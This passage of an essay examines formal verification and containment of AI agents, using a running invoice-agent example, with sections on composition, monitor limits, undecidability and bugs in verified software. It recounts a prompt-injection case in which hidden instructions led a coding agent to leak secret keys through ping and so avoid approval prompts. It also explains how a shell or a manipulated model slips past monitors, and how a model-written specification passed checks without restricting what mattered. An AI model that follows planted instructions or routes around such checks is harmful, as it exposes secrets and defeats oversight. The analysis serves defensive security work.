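Each component is secure alone because its response to a cancel command doesn't reveal whether it has received secret messages. It can always stay silent, and it can always report "nothing to cancel", since it may already have passed on every secret message it received. McCullough then connected two such components in a loop, so that A sends its secret messages to B and B sends them back to A, and any secret message that enters circulates forever. A passes the cancel command to B instantly, so both check at the same moment. If a secret message has entered the loop, one of them must be holding it and can't report "nothing to cancel". An observer who sees both reports therefore knows that no secret message ever entered the system.

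McLean also estimates the size of the leak. He assumes that a component holding no secret message reports half the time, and that each component works too fast for a malicious program on the secret side to find it busy. Neither component leaks anything alone. In the loop, both reports appear 25% of the time if the malicious program sends no messages and never if it floods the system with them. He puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although his probabilities give 0.16. At either rate, a thousand symbols could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

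Feedback causes the failure. McLean proves that generalised noninterference survives when two components run side by side, and when one sends its output to the other without receiving anything back. With feedback, the outputs in a run of A must match the inputs in a run of B, and vice versa, at every moment, and few pairs of runs do. The policy requires certain runs to exist, and the feedback loop eliminates them, much as refinement does. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, also prove that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and give a method of composition that preserves it with feedback.

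Stricter conditions can still hold when components are connected with feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents one, called restrictiveness, and shows that a system built from restrictive components is also restrictive. McLean proposes a simpler condition, separability, which requires every possible secret behaviour to be compatible with every possible public behaviour. This rules out some useful systems, such as one that records public events in a secret audit log, because the public events affect the secret ones.

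The problem also affects the secrecy condition that several practical tools enforce, including Jif and SPARK Examiner. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each satisfy this condition and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel, even if each gets its fair share of turns.

Most AI agents contain this kind of loop. The language model calls a tool and uses the result to select its next action, and some agents call other agents that call them back. Proving that each tool leaks no secrets therefore doesn't prove that the whole agent leaks none. The firm's payment limit still holds when a loop is added, as long as the monitor checks every request, because the loop cannot turn a permitted payment into a forbidden one.

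### Universal composability

Cryptography offers a more encouraging result. In 2001 Ran Canetti introduced universal composability, a definition of security designed so that protocols that meet it remain secure in any surroundings. The designer first describes an ideal functionality F, an imaginary trusted party that does the job perfectly. For a secure channel, F delivers the sender's message unaltered to the recipient, and an eavesdropper learns only its length.

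A real protocol π realises F if, for every adversary 𝒜, there is a simulator S such that, for every environment Z,

EXEC(π, 𝒜, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, S, Z)

The environment represents everything outside the protocol. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the adversary throughout. In the ideal case the simulator replaces the adversary, with access only to what F reveals. The symbol ≈ means that the environment can distinguish the two cases only negligibly better than by guessing. Every attack on π therefore has a counterpart against F, and the designer has chosen F so that such attacks achieve very little.

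Canetti's theorem is that engineers can replace F with π in a larger protocol and no environment will be able to distinguish the new version from the original. This remains true when many copies run at once alongside unrelated protocols. The firm's engineers could prove their payment system correct with an ideal channel to the bank and then substitute a real protocol that realises it. Feedback doesn't break this guarantee, because the definition covers every environment, including those that send the protocol's outputs back to it as inputs.

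The theorem applies only if the adversary and the environment have limited computing power, and most proofs also rely on a conjecture that some problem is hard to compute. Separate copies of a protocol can share secret state, such as a signing key, only if a further proof covers the sharing. Some tasks also need trusted setup, such as a public random string that neither party chose. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties cannot achieve a universally composable commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, without such setup.

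The larger system also gains only the guarantees that F describes. An ideal channel keeps the agent's payment private and unaltered in transit, but it does not prevent the agent from paying a fraudster.

### A theorem that allows any action

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies these ideas to agent frameworks, the ordinary code that turns a language model's output into actions. Its main theorem has the same purpose as gov_safe in McCann's work, but the paper states explicitly which policy each effect must satisfy and what must be true of the deployed system.

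One approach starts by replacing the AI with a source of arbitrary actions. Its code, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, declares the model as a method with no body that may return any value of type Action. The framework has to enforce its policy for every possible action, so the proof does not depend on how the model was trained or on its goals.

They then describe the framework as a system that receives an action a, moves from state s to state s′, and produces a boundary event e. A boundary event is a modelled effect on the outside world, such as a payment. A rejected action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step.

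The proof uses an abstract model M and a more detailed model I of the implementation. M must satisfy its own policy, Π_M, at every step for every possible sequence of actions, which Moon and Varshney call abstract havoc safety. I must also refine M, which requires a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events such that:

- R holds between the initial states.
- Whenever R holds and I takes a step on action a, M can take a step on the same action that produces a related event and ends in a related state.
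- If the step in M satisfies Π_M, the matching step in I satisfies the concrete policy, Π_I.

The theorem is that every step of I then satisfies Π_I. To prove it, Moon and Varshney take any run of I and construct a matching run of M step by step, using the same actions. Abstract safety holds for every sequence of actions, so it holds for this one, and the last condition extends the result to I.

Both models are still mathematical objects, and a corollary connects them to the deployed system. If every externally visible effect of the running system corresponds to an event in I, then every such effect satisfies the policy. Moon and Varshney assume this correspondence, which they call effect exclusivity, without proving it.

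The policy concerns one step of one run, so it is a trace property and survives refinement. For the same reason, it cannot express noninterference. Moon and Varshney list the theft of sensitive data among the harms their method can prevent. The method can stop the agent from sending anything to an unapproved address, but not from hiding a secret in a message to an approved one.

### The invoice agent, with and without a shell

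Suppose the firm's agent has three actions: read an email, request a payment and send a summary to the accountant. The implementation keeps a list L of the day's payments, while the abstract model keeps only their total, t. The relation R holds exactly when t equals the sum of L. The policy permits a payment of x euros only if the account is on the approved list, x ≤ 500, and t + x ≤ 2,000.

The fraudster's email persuades the model to request a payment of 480 euros to a new account. The account isn't on the list, so the framework produces an event with no effect and leaves L and t unchanged. The model then makes five requests to pay an approved supplier 480 euros. The framework makes the first four payments, which total 1,920 euros, and rejects the fifth because it would raise the total to 2,400. Each time the implementation adds 480 to L, the abstract model adds 480 to t, so R still holds.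 The theorem extends this reasoning to every possible sequence of requests.

The engineers also have to define the action type carefully. If it allowed negative amounts, a "payment" of −1,920 euros to an approved account would satisfy all three conditions and reset the total to zero. The agent could then make four more payments. Dafny would accept the proof, because the policy as written would still hold.

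Now the firm adds a fourth action, RunCommand(text), which passes any text to a command shell. Many agents have such a tool because it lets them do almost anything on the computer. The model writes a short program that connects to the bank and pays the fraudster 5,000 euros. The framework produces no payment event, so its record of the day's payments stays empty.

The engineers could leave the shell's effects out of the model. Effect exclusivity is then false and the corollary does not apply, although the theorem about M and I remains true. Or they could represent everything the shell does as a single event, "ran this command". That restores exclusivity, but the policy must then allow or block commands based on their text alone. A policy that allows every command is easy to verify but guarantees only that the shell ran the commands the agent requested. Allowing only a short list of exact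 commands would be safer, but the firm would no longer have a general shell. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

A verified kernel could restore much of the guarantee. If the shell ran as a separate program on seL4, with no capability to reach the bank or the payment component, the kernel's integrity theorem would support the claim that every payment passes through the framework. This applies the assume-guarantee rule again, since the kernel guarantees what the framework assumes. The firm could then allow arbitrary commands and keep its payment limit, if the kernel's assumptions held. Moon and Varshney similarly recommend placing a sandbox beneath the framework, though they note that engineers audit ordinary sandboxes but do not formally verify them.

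They also claim that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of actions that pass through the framework, because the theorem covers all of them. For the deployed system, it is true only if effect exclusivity has no gaps, because a more capable model is more likely to find any that exist.

### The PocketFlow trial

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph whose nodes perform tasks, and each node's output determines which node runs next. Moon and Varshney verified this dispatch loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

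The file rule shows how much a policy's wording matters. The main lemma requires each recorded path to start with the name of the workspace folder. A path that starts there and then uses ".." to leave the folder would still pass a plain text comparison. The rule therefore works only if other code resolves such paths first.

Writing the specifications and proofs by hand would have been slow, so Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which language models wrote them and Dafny checked them. They worried that a model that could see the code would write a specification that merely described what the code did, so they added an information barrier. The model derived the safety property from the interface and a trusted template, without seeing the implementation.

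Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final proof attempt. Dafny had to accept it as well-formed within 30 seconds. The proof had to fail when the pipeline removed most of its central invariant, a check that guards against specifications that anything would satisfy. The proof also had to fail when a language model inserted a plausible error.

The evaluation covered two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions, and ran the pipeline on each with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. Every path through the workflows passed the checks, and Dafny completed every proof. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, and each run used 1.6 million to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. When the verified code was compiled to Python and tested with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions,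 it recorded only permitted events.

The barrier made little difference for the file-reading agent. The template already had a field for the files the agent read, and the specification written without the barrier contained only a few extra details copied from the code.

The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had no fields for retrieved documents or for a list of approved ones. The closest match was its fields for tool calls and approved tools. With the barrier, the model recorded each document as a tool call. The names were wrong, but Dafny proved the intended property, that the agent read only approved documents.

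Without the barrier, the model correctly distinguished documents from tool calls and left the tool-call field empty throughout. The safety property required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list. Since none were recorded, the property was true whatever documents the agent read. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny verified it, although it did not restrict the effect that mattered.

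The checks missed this because they tested the invariant the proof relied on, not the individual safety rules. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one event that can occur. This would have caught the empty tool-call field, but it would miss an agent that called one approved tool and also read documents the specification never recorded, because the approved call would give the tool-call rule something to check.

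## The objection that a layer cannot judge what a model means

A more careful specification would have caught the document agent in the PocketFlow trial, because a framework can record when an agent reads a document. The deeper objection from critics of the layered approach is that the same action can be honest or dishonest. A layer works with actions and their arguments, so even a complete record of what an agent did may not show whether it deceived anyone. Older results in computer security make much of this objection precise and show its limits.

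### What a run-time monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program one step at a time and stopping it before it breaks a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and security kernels work this way, and so does the monitor in front of the firm's payment component. He excluded mechanisms that use anything beyond the observed steps, such as a compiler that analyses the program's code in advance.

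A policy P, in his definition, is a condition on the whole set Π of a program's possible runs. A monitor sees only the run in progress, so it can enforce P only if some test P̂ on single runs satisfies

P(Π) ⇔ for every run σ in Π, P̂(σ)

He added two conditions. If a partial run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too, because the program might stop at that point. Every run that fails must already fail after finitely many steps, because a monitor has to act at some definite moment. Together these conditions describe a safety property. Noninterference is not a safety property, because it compares several runs. A promise that something will eventually happen is not one either. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

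Some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, no monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds, because no monitor can stop the clock. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from those that it can only observe. The firm's monitor can block a payment request, but it can only observe that a payment deadline has passed.

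Schneider wrote such policies as small state machines. The rule "send no message after reading a file" needs two states, one for before any file has been read and one for after. The machine enforces the rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, and he warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a failure of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running ping, which tests network connections. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that led the agent to read secret keys and ping an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Engineers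 can fix this by adding ping to the definition of sending, but other failures can't be fixed this way.

### Two identical payments

Let obs(σ) be the sequence of events that a monitor sees during run σ. Its verdict depends on nothing else, so

if obs(σ) = obs(τ), then verdict(σ) = verdict(τ)

Schneider did not state this consequence, but it follows at once from his definition of a monitor. Suppose that the firm requires its invoice agent to give a reason for each payment. In one run, a supplier has delivered forty boxes of paper, and the agent reads the delivery note and requests payment. In another run, nothing has arrived, but someone at the supplier has sent an email that manipulates the model into claiming otherwise. Both times, the monitor receives the same request:

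pay(account 17, 480 euros, order 7731, "goods received")

In both requests, the account is on the approved list, the amount is below 500 euros and the order is on file. If the monitor sees only the requests, it must pay both or block both. Choosing at random does not help. If the monitor blocks such requests with probability q, it wrongly blocks the honest one with probability q and wrongly pays the dishonest one with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add up to 1, so the monitor does no better than a coin toss. A formal proof of the monitor's code would not change these error rates.

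Dishonest runs may leave some trace. Let d be the total variation distance between the events in honest and dishonest runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of event sequences under the two kinds of run. A standard result in statistics is that the two error rates add up to at least 1 − d. If a model closely imitates honest behaviour, d is near zero. However, evidence can accumulate over many payments, so an auditor may find a pattern that no single request reveals.

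The firm can also change the monitor's inputs. If a warehouse worker scans every delivery and the monitor reads the scanner's records, the two runs differ because only one contains a scan for order 7731. "The goods arrived" is then a boundary property, as long as the worker scans honestly. This works because the agent does not control the scanner's records. If it could edit them, the two runs could look identical again.

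With the two payments, the firm lacked evidence, but in other cases more evidence is not enough because the firm lacks a definition of what the monitor should check. Suppose the monitor sees both the firm's whole ledger and the agent's weekly summary for the accountant. It now has the evidence to distinguish a false summary from a true one, but it still needs a test that a computer can carry out, and nobody has written one for "this summary is not misleading". A summary could list every payment correctly and still bury a suspicious one in a long paragraph about stationery.

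The identical-payments argument applies only to monitors that watch from outside. Schneider left open how much more a mechanism could enforce if it had access to the program. A tool that examined a language model's internal activations might distinguish the two payments. But its readings would be measurements with their own error rate, and engineers would have no proof that they were interpreting them correctly.

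### Authority used for the wrong purpose

An honest program can also misuse its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

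Every check followed its rules. The compiler had one authority from the customer and another from the company, and Hardy writes that it "had no way of expressing these intents" when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen Boolean operators.

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The customer gives the compiler a token that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. A customer who has no token for the billing file cannot pass one on, and the compiler never has to work out whose authority applies.

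An AI agent is in the compiler's position because it acts with the firm's authority while reading text from strangers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the problem in OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access to online services. A service can check that an agent's access token is valid and carries the right permissions, but an attacker's text may still lead the agent to use those permissions on the wrong target. Capabilities help here too. If the purchasing department issues a payment token with each order, a fraudster who emails a new account number cannot supply a token for it.

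This suggests a general reply to the objection, which is to require every action to carry a statement of its purpose and to check that statement. Hardy's case supports the reply only in part, because his compiler's fixed code would use the customer's token for debugging output every time. A language model decides which token to use by interpreting text. If it holds tokens for two open orders, an email may cause it to pay the wrong one. If the model also writes its own statements of purpose, a manipulated model can falsely write "goods received". The statement adds evidence only if it comes from someone else, such as an employee who confirms the delivery. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* has a related requirement that only an authorised user, administrator or developer may set policies and that outside content may not loosen them.

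### Checks that belong at the ends

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives a more general reason to doubt guarantees from low layers. It argues that some functions can be implemented completely only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the ends of a communication system. Its main example is copying a file between two computers. The network may deliver every packet intact, but a disk can misread the file or a program can garble it before it reaches the network. A careful application therefore computes a checksum of the file as stored at the destination, compares it with the original's and tries again if they differ. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces retries but does not make the result more correct.

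"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT. A network checked each packet on its way from one gateway to the next, and programmers assumed that this protected their data for the whole journey. But nothing checked the data while a gateway copied it between its own buffers, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million as it did so. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

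Duplicate requests illustrate how the argument applies to the invoice agent. A network can discard a packet that arrives twice, but if an application sends the same request twice, the network treats the two as separate messages. Similarly, the firm's payment component may pay each request only once, but it will pay the same invoice twice if the agent submits two requests for it. Preventing this requires a check that can detect when two requests are for the same invoice.

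The end-to-end argument does not apply unchanged to AI, because it leaves the final check to the application, which here is the part that nobody trusts. *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*, a set of lecture notes by Witchel (2025), quotes the original paper's caution that "one must use some care to identify the end points". In a payment, the end points are the firm and its supplier, so the final check belongs to someone who compares what the firm paid with what it received.

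Saltzer and colleagues also see a use for low layers. A network that automatically encrypts all traffic can stop a misbehaving program from exposing readable data to outsiders. The application still needs its own encryption to establish who sent a message, so they regard the two mechanisms as complementary. Their paper therefore supports using a layer to confine an AI agent, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the layer could verify whether the agent did its job correctly.

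Permitted outputs can also combine into a forbidden result, just as permitted operations can in Zhao and colleagues' design. *LLM Censorship* (2023) concludes that developers should therefore treat controlling outputs as a security problem. The invoice agent could evade the 500-euro limit by splitting a 900-euro purchase into two payments of 450 euros. A monitor that keeps totals for each order would detect this if both payments cite the same order and pass through the same monitor.

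### What undecidability implies

Some critics go further and claim that mathematics rules out containment altogether. McCann's appeal to Rice's theorem, which does not rule out proofs about particular programs, was one version. The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), who argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Their proof uses the halting problem:

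1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(P, x) always determines correctly whether program P, given input x, will harm people.
2. Take any program T with an input i, and run it where it can do no harm.
3. Write a new program that runs T on i and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. Harm would answer "yes" for the new program exactly when T finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

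The proof is sound, but it does not establish what the title claims. It rules out a procedure that answers correctly for every program, but not a checker that may also answer "unknown". An operator could run only programs that come with a proof of safety and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. The system would be less useful, but it would not let a harmful program through if the definition of harm was right.

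A monitor does not need to predict what a program will do, either. It can let the program in step 3 run, whether or not T ever finishes, and block the harmful action if the program attempts it. The invoice monitor likewise compares the amount in each request with 500 when the request arrives, without predicting which requests the model will make.

A language model with fixed limits on its input and output always finishes running, so engineers could in principle test any computable property of its outputs by trying every possible input. There are far too many inputs for this to be practical, so the obstacle for such a system is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability.

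All of these ways around undecidability assume that someone can define harm precisely enough for a computer to test. A monitor can block the harmful action in step 3 only if it recognises the action as harmful. Undecidability therefore adds little to the critics' case, which depends much more on whether anyone can write that definition.

### The semantic gap in agent systems

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026), which compares what agents need with what existing platforms provide, treats the missing definition as an open engineering problem. SELinux, a security system for Linux, evaluates each system call against rules in a formal language, and the program cannot influence the result. Rules for agents must apply to prompts, tool arguments and outputs in ordinary language, and Steinder and Franke report that no formal policy language with decidable evaluation yet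 exists for these. Current products use language models as classifiers instead, which makes enforcement probabilistic.

They give the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard, which deletes records in bulk. The call is well formed, but the agent misunderstood "old". They propose that platforms classify actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible and require extra authorisation for irreversible ones. A gateway could enforce that rule without interpreting the request, but someone would first have to classify every tool correctly.

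*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the gap to missing layers. An operating system controls which files a browser may write, while the browser decides which websites receive which cookies, because only the browser has the concept of a cookie. An agent turns a general instruction into low-level tool calls, with no layer in between that has the concepts used in the policy. The paper's example policies are "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions". What counts as sensitive or harmful depends on the context, and according to the paper, formal policy languages cannot express either term.

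The paper proposes translating instructions into formal policies and states what a correct translation would require. If N is the instruction in ordinary language and P the formal policy, then for every action a and every state s that the system can reach,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

Nobody can check this directly, because N is ambiguous. Someone must first decide which websites are trusted and which data are sensitive. Even then, any automatic comparison of N with P may be wrong, so the paper calls for methods that bound the remaining disagreement. Using a second language model to write the policy does not remove the problem, because that model becomes part of the trusted base without a specification of its own.

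A layer can label data by source, as Zhao and colleagues propose, and restrict where the data may go, instead of judging what they mean. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption at present is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. The firm could not ban payments that depend on outside email, because every invoice arrives that way, but it could ban outside email from changing a supplier's account number. This rule would stop a common fraud without anyone deciding whether an email is genuine.

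The firm can also limit what the agent can express. Ordinary code could compute the weekly totals from the ledger, leaving the agent only to choose one of eight standard remarks. The totals would then be as reliable as the ledger and the code, and the agent's choice could carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information a week, apart from any signal in its timing. But the accountant would lose the explanations that made the summary useful. A narrow interface also offers little protection when the choice itself is harmful. An agent that can output only "accept" or "reject" for each job applicant can still discriminate against hundreds of people.

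### What attestation and certificates certify

Cryptography can make statements about AI systems very hard to forge, and people easily mistake this for making them true in the sense that matters. Attestation, for example, often relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a hash of the code loaded there.

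A fraudulent email that arrives later, as data, changes neither the agent's code nor the model's weights, so the attestation remains valid while the model follows the fraudster's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues write that the hardware cannot distinguish an agent reasoning genuinely from "an agent whose reasoning has been hijacked". The agent's credentials stay valid for the same reason. Including a hash of the model in the agent's digital identity would reveal that someone had replaced the model, but not that someone had manipulated it.

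Otsuka and colleagues also examine behavioural contracts, which attach formal rules to an agent's identity and check them while the agent runs. An agent that obeys every rule while pursuing a different goal passes every check, as in the case of the two identical payments. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent. Attestation is still useful for the layer itself, since a bank could use it to confirm that the firm is running the monitor that engineers verified.

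Certificates can cover individual actions as well as loaded code. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an agent attach to each important action a proof that it satisfies a formal policy. The method translates logical formulas into arithmetic expressions, with zero standing for "true" and any positive number for "false". The equation t = t′ becomes (t − t′)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

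For the invoice agent, suppose the policy is that the account a must be 17 or 23 and the amount x must equal the amount m on the purchase order. The translation is

(a − 17)² · (a − 23)² + (x − m)² = 0

A payment of 480 euros to account 17 for a 480-euro order gives zero and passes. The same payment to account 99 gives 82² · 76² = 38,837,824 and fails. The agent would supply a short cryptographic proof that some data w make the expression for its action equal to zero. In one version of the scheme, w can stay private, so a bank could confirm that a payment matched a purchase order without seeing the order. If the bank is allowed to see all the data and the rule is this simple, it could do the arithmetic itself instead.

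The certificate establishes, on standard cryptographic assumptions and with a small chance of error, that the numbers satisfy the formula, but not that the paper was delivered. If the firm added a signed delivery record to the private data, the proof would show that the signature was valid, but the signer could have lied. Gabbay states that a certificate does not prove that the policy was well chosen or that the translation into polynomials was free of bugs. He writes that the gap between a formal policy and what people need from it "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". He describes the cryptographic implementation as ongoing work and reports no performance measurements for it.

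### Whether anyone can write the specification

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a broader case against formal guarantees, directed at proposals such as those of Tegmark and Omohundro. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and support conclusions about the world only through a model of it, and that nobody has a good enough model for the threats that matter most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, for example, would require predicting its effects on the human body in more detail than biology can provide. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist at Anthropic, has likewise argued that nobody knows how to write the specifications such guarantees require.

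Omohundro replies that a useful specification does not have to describe the whole world. Engineers can prove limits on the machines and resources that a dangerous plan would need. For example, a DNA synthesiser might accept only orders signed by an approved laboratory. That rule is easy to specify, unlike a rule that the DNA sequence must be harmless.

The two sides are partly discussing different properties. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have a strong case on content properties, and Omohundro's reply does not formally define harm. He is right that a system can restrict dangerous equipment without such a definition. But the approved laboratory must then decide which sequences to sign, using the same incomplete biology, and people must know in advance which equipment to restrict. A proof of the signature check would leave both decisions to human judgment. *Governable AI* likewise assumes, in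 H3, that people can write adequate rules.

In Schneider's theory, a monitor that cannot test a policy can always enforce a stricter one instead. Blocking all payments, for instance, guarantees that no fraudulent payment goes through, but it also blocks legitimate ones. Engineers have to find a rule strict enough to prevent most of the harm but loose enough to leave the agent useful, and the terms in which a kernel can express rules are often too coarse for this. Schneider argued that policies written in terms of the application itself can come closer to what people intend.

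For payments, such a rule can work well. The firm's daily limit caps its losses at 2,000 euros a day even if every request is dishonest. The total loss depends on how soon someone notices. If the accountant compares payments with deliveries every twenty working days, a dishonest agent could take up to 40,000 euros before she finds out. A daily comparison would keep the loss near 2,000. The verified limit and the human check therefore work together to limit the loss, as the end-to-end argument would suggest.

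The weekly summary has no comparable limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* restricts its claims to the point where an agent acts, and it sets aside deception and false statements within models. Yet an agent can cause harm by influencing what people do. If a misleading sentence in the summary persuades the accountant to stop checking a supplier, her decision never passes through the layer beneath the agent.

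## Bugs found in formally verified software

A daily payment limit holds only if the software that enforces it works. Developers verify a layer to make sure of that, but people who have searched verified software for bugs have usually found some. The location of a bug determines what becomes of the theorem:

- In proved code, a bug would mean that the code breaks a correct specification despite a checked proof. This can happen only if something else, such as the proof checker, has also failed.
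- In the specification, a bug means that the theorem describes the wrong behaviour. A false axiom, which is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, does similar damage.
- In the unverified code around the proved part, such as a wrapper or a file parser, a bug leaves the theorem true, but the program can still fail.
- In the trusted base, a bug makes one of the theorem's assumptions false, so the theorem no longer applies to the running program.

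### Compilers and distributed systems

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and described the work in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a checksum of their variables at the end. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs.

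One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which processes the C source and had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced some invalid instructions that the assembler rejected. They also found a handful of crashes. After about six years of processor time, they had found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation steps, although they had found bugs in the optimisation steps of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

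Other researchers did find mistakes in CompCert's proved parts. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, cites two that Kang and colleagues found. One was in an analysis of the values that variables can take, and the proof did not rule it out because the specification was too weak. The other was in a helper function whose proof used a false axiom. Random testing reveals such a mistake only if a generated program triggers it, so the earlier result was good evidence for the proved code but could not show that its specification was complete.

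Distributed systems, which run on several machines and must keep data consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes, depend more heavily on their surroundings. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar), found over more than eight months of code review and testing. Eleven were in the shim (the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk), three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The researchers also looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right by hand, and found none.

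Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Because of a specification fault, IronFleet's proof did not establish that the system carries out each request exactly once. A firm that ran its payment component on such a system could not have relied on the proof to prevent double payments.

Many of the shim bugs arose because the proofs, though correct, relied on network or operating system behavior that the shim did not provide. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit to test these assumptions, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing can therefore be very effective for the parts of a system that a proof does not cover.

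### The dispute over libcrux

A cryptographic library deals less with networks and disks, so it should have fewer such mismatches. Yet libcrux, a partly verified library written in Rust, became the subject of a long public dispute in 2026. Its developer was Cryspen, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Franziskus Kiefer and Jonathan Protzenko founded in 2021, according to Cryspen's *About us*. In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into CE Labs, a spin-off under Kiefer (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and it has since renamed itself pereq. The critics' texts use both "Cryspen" and "CE Labs", but the dispute began in February, before the spin-off.

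The main critic is Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi's firm released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026, so he has a conflict of interest. But the source code is public, and Cryspen fixed several of the bugs he reported.

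The bug with the clearest effect on users was in unverified code. It was a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the post-quantum protocol of the messaging app Signal. Other bugs in unverified code were a missing check on public keys and a message counter that could overflow and repeat a number meant to be used only once. Two more were faulty checks in the code that verifies signatures made with ML-DSA, a digital signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

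Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes which parts of the ML-DSA code are covered by verification. The project's build file lists 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic, encoding and type definitions. The list excludes the top-level code for generating keys, signing and verifying signatures. Cryspen fixed both faulty checks on 4 March.

Two of the four faults in specifications and proofs were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, also designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits before sending them. Its arithmetic is modulo 3329, so compression involves dividing by 3329 and rounding, while decompression divides by 2^d and rounds. To round a division by N using whole numbers, a programmer adds about N/2 and then discards the remainder. The correct formula for decompression is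 therefore

decompress(x) = ⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification had

decompress(x) = ⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and is correct for compression. Whoever wrote the specification had evidently used it for decompression too. When d = 4, the specification decompresses 0 to 104 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for every d in use. This is correct for the smaller values of d, but when d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

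The other ML-KEM specification fault was in encryption. ML-KEM converts polynomials to a form it can multiply quickly, and it has to convert the product back before adding it to ordinary polynomials. One line of the specification left out the conversion back. In both cases the Rust code was correct, and a comment in the source accurately described the missing step.

The developers did not notice the mistake in the specification because they had never completed the proofs linking it to the code. F*, the verification language they used, lets a developer "admit" a statement, or accept it without proof, and the build settings admitted the module that should have connected the code to the specification. Symbolic Software writes that completing the proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definitions, but the proofs would probably have failed and exposed the mistake, because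 correct code does not satisfy an incorrect specification.

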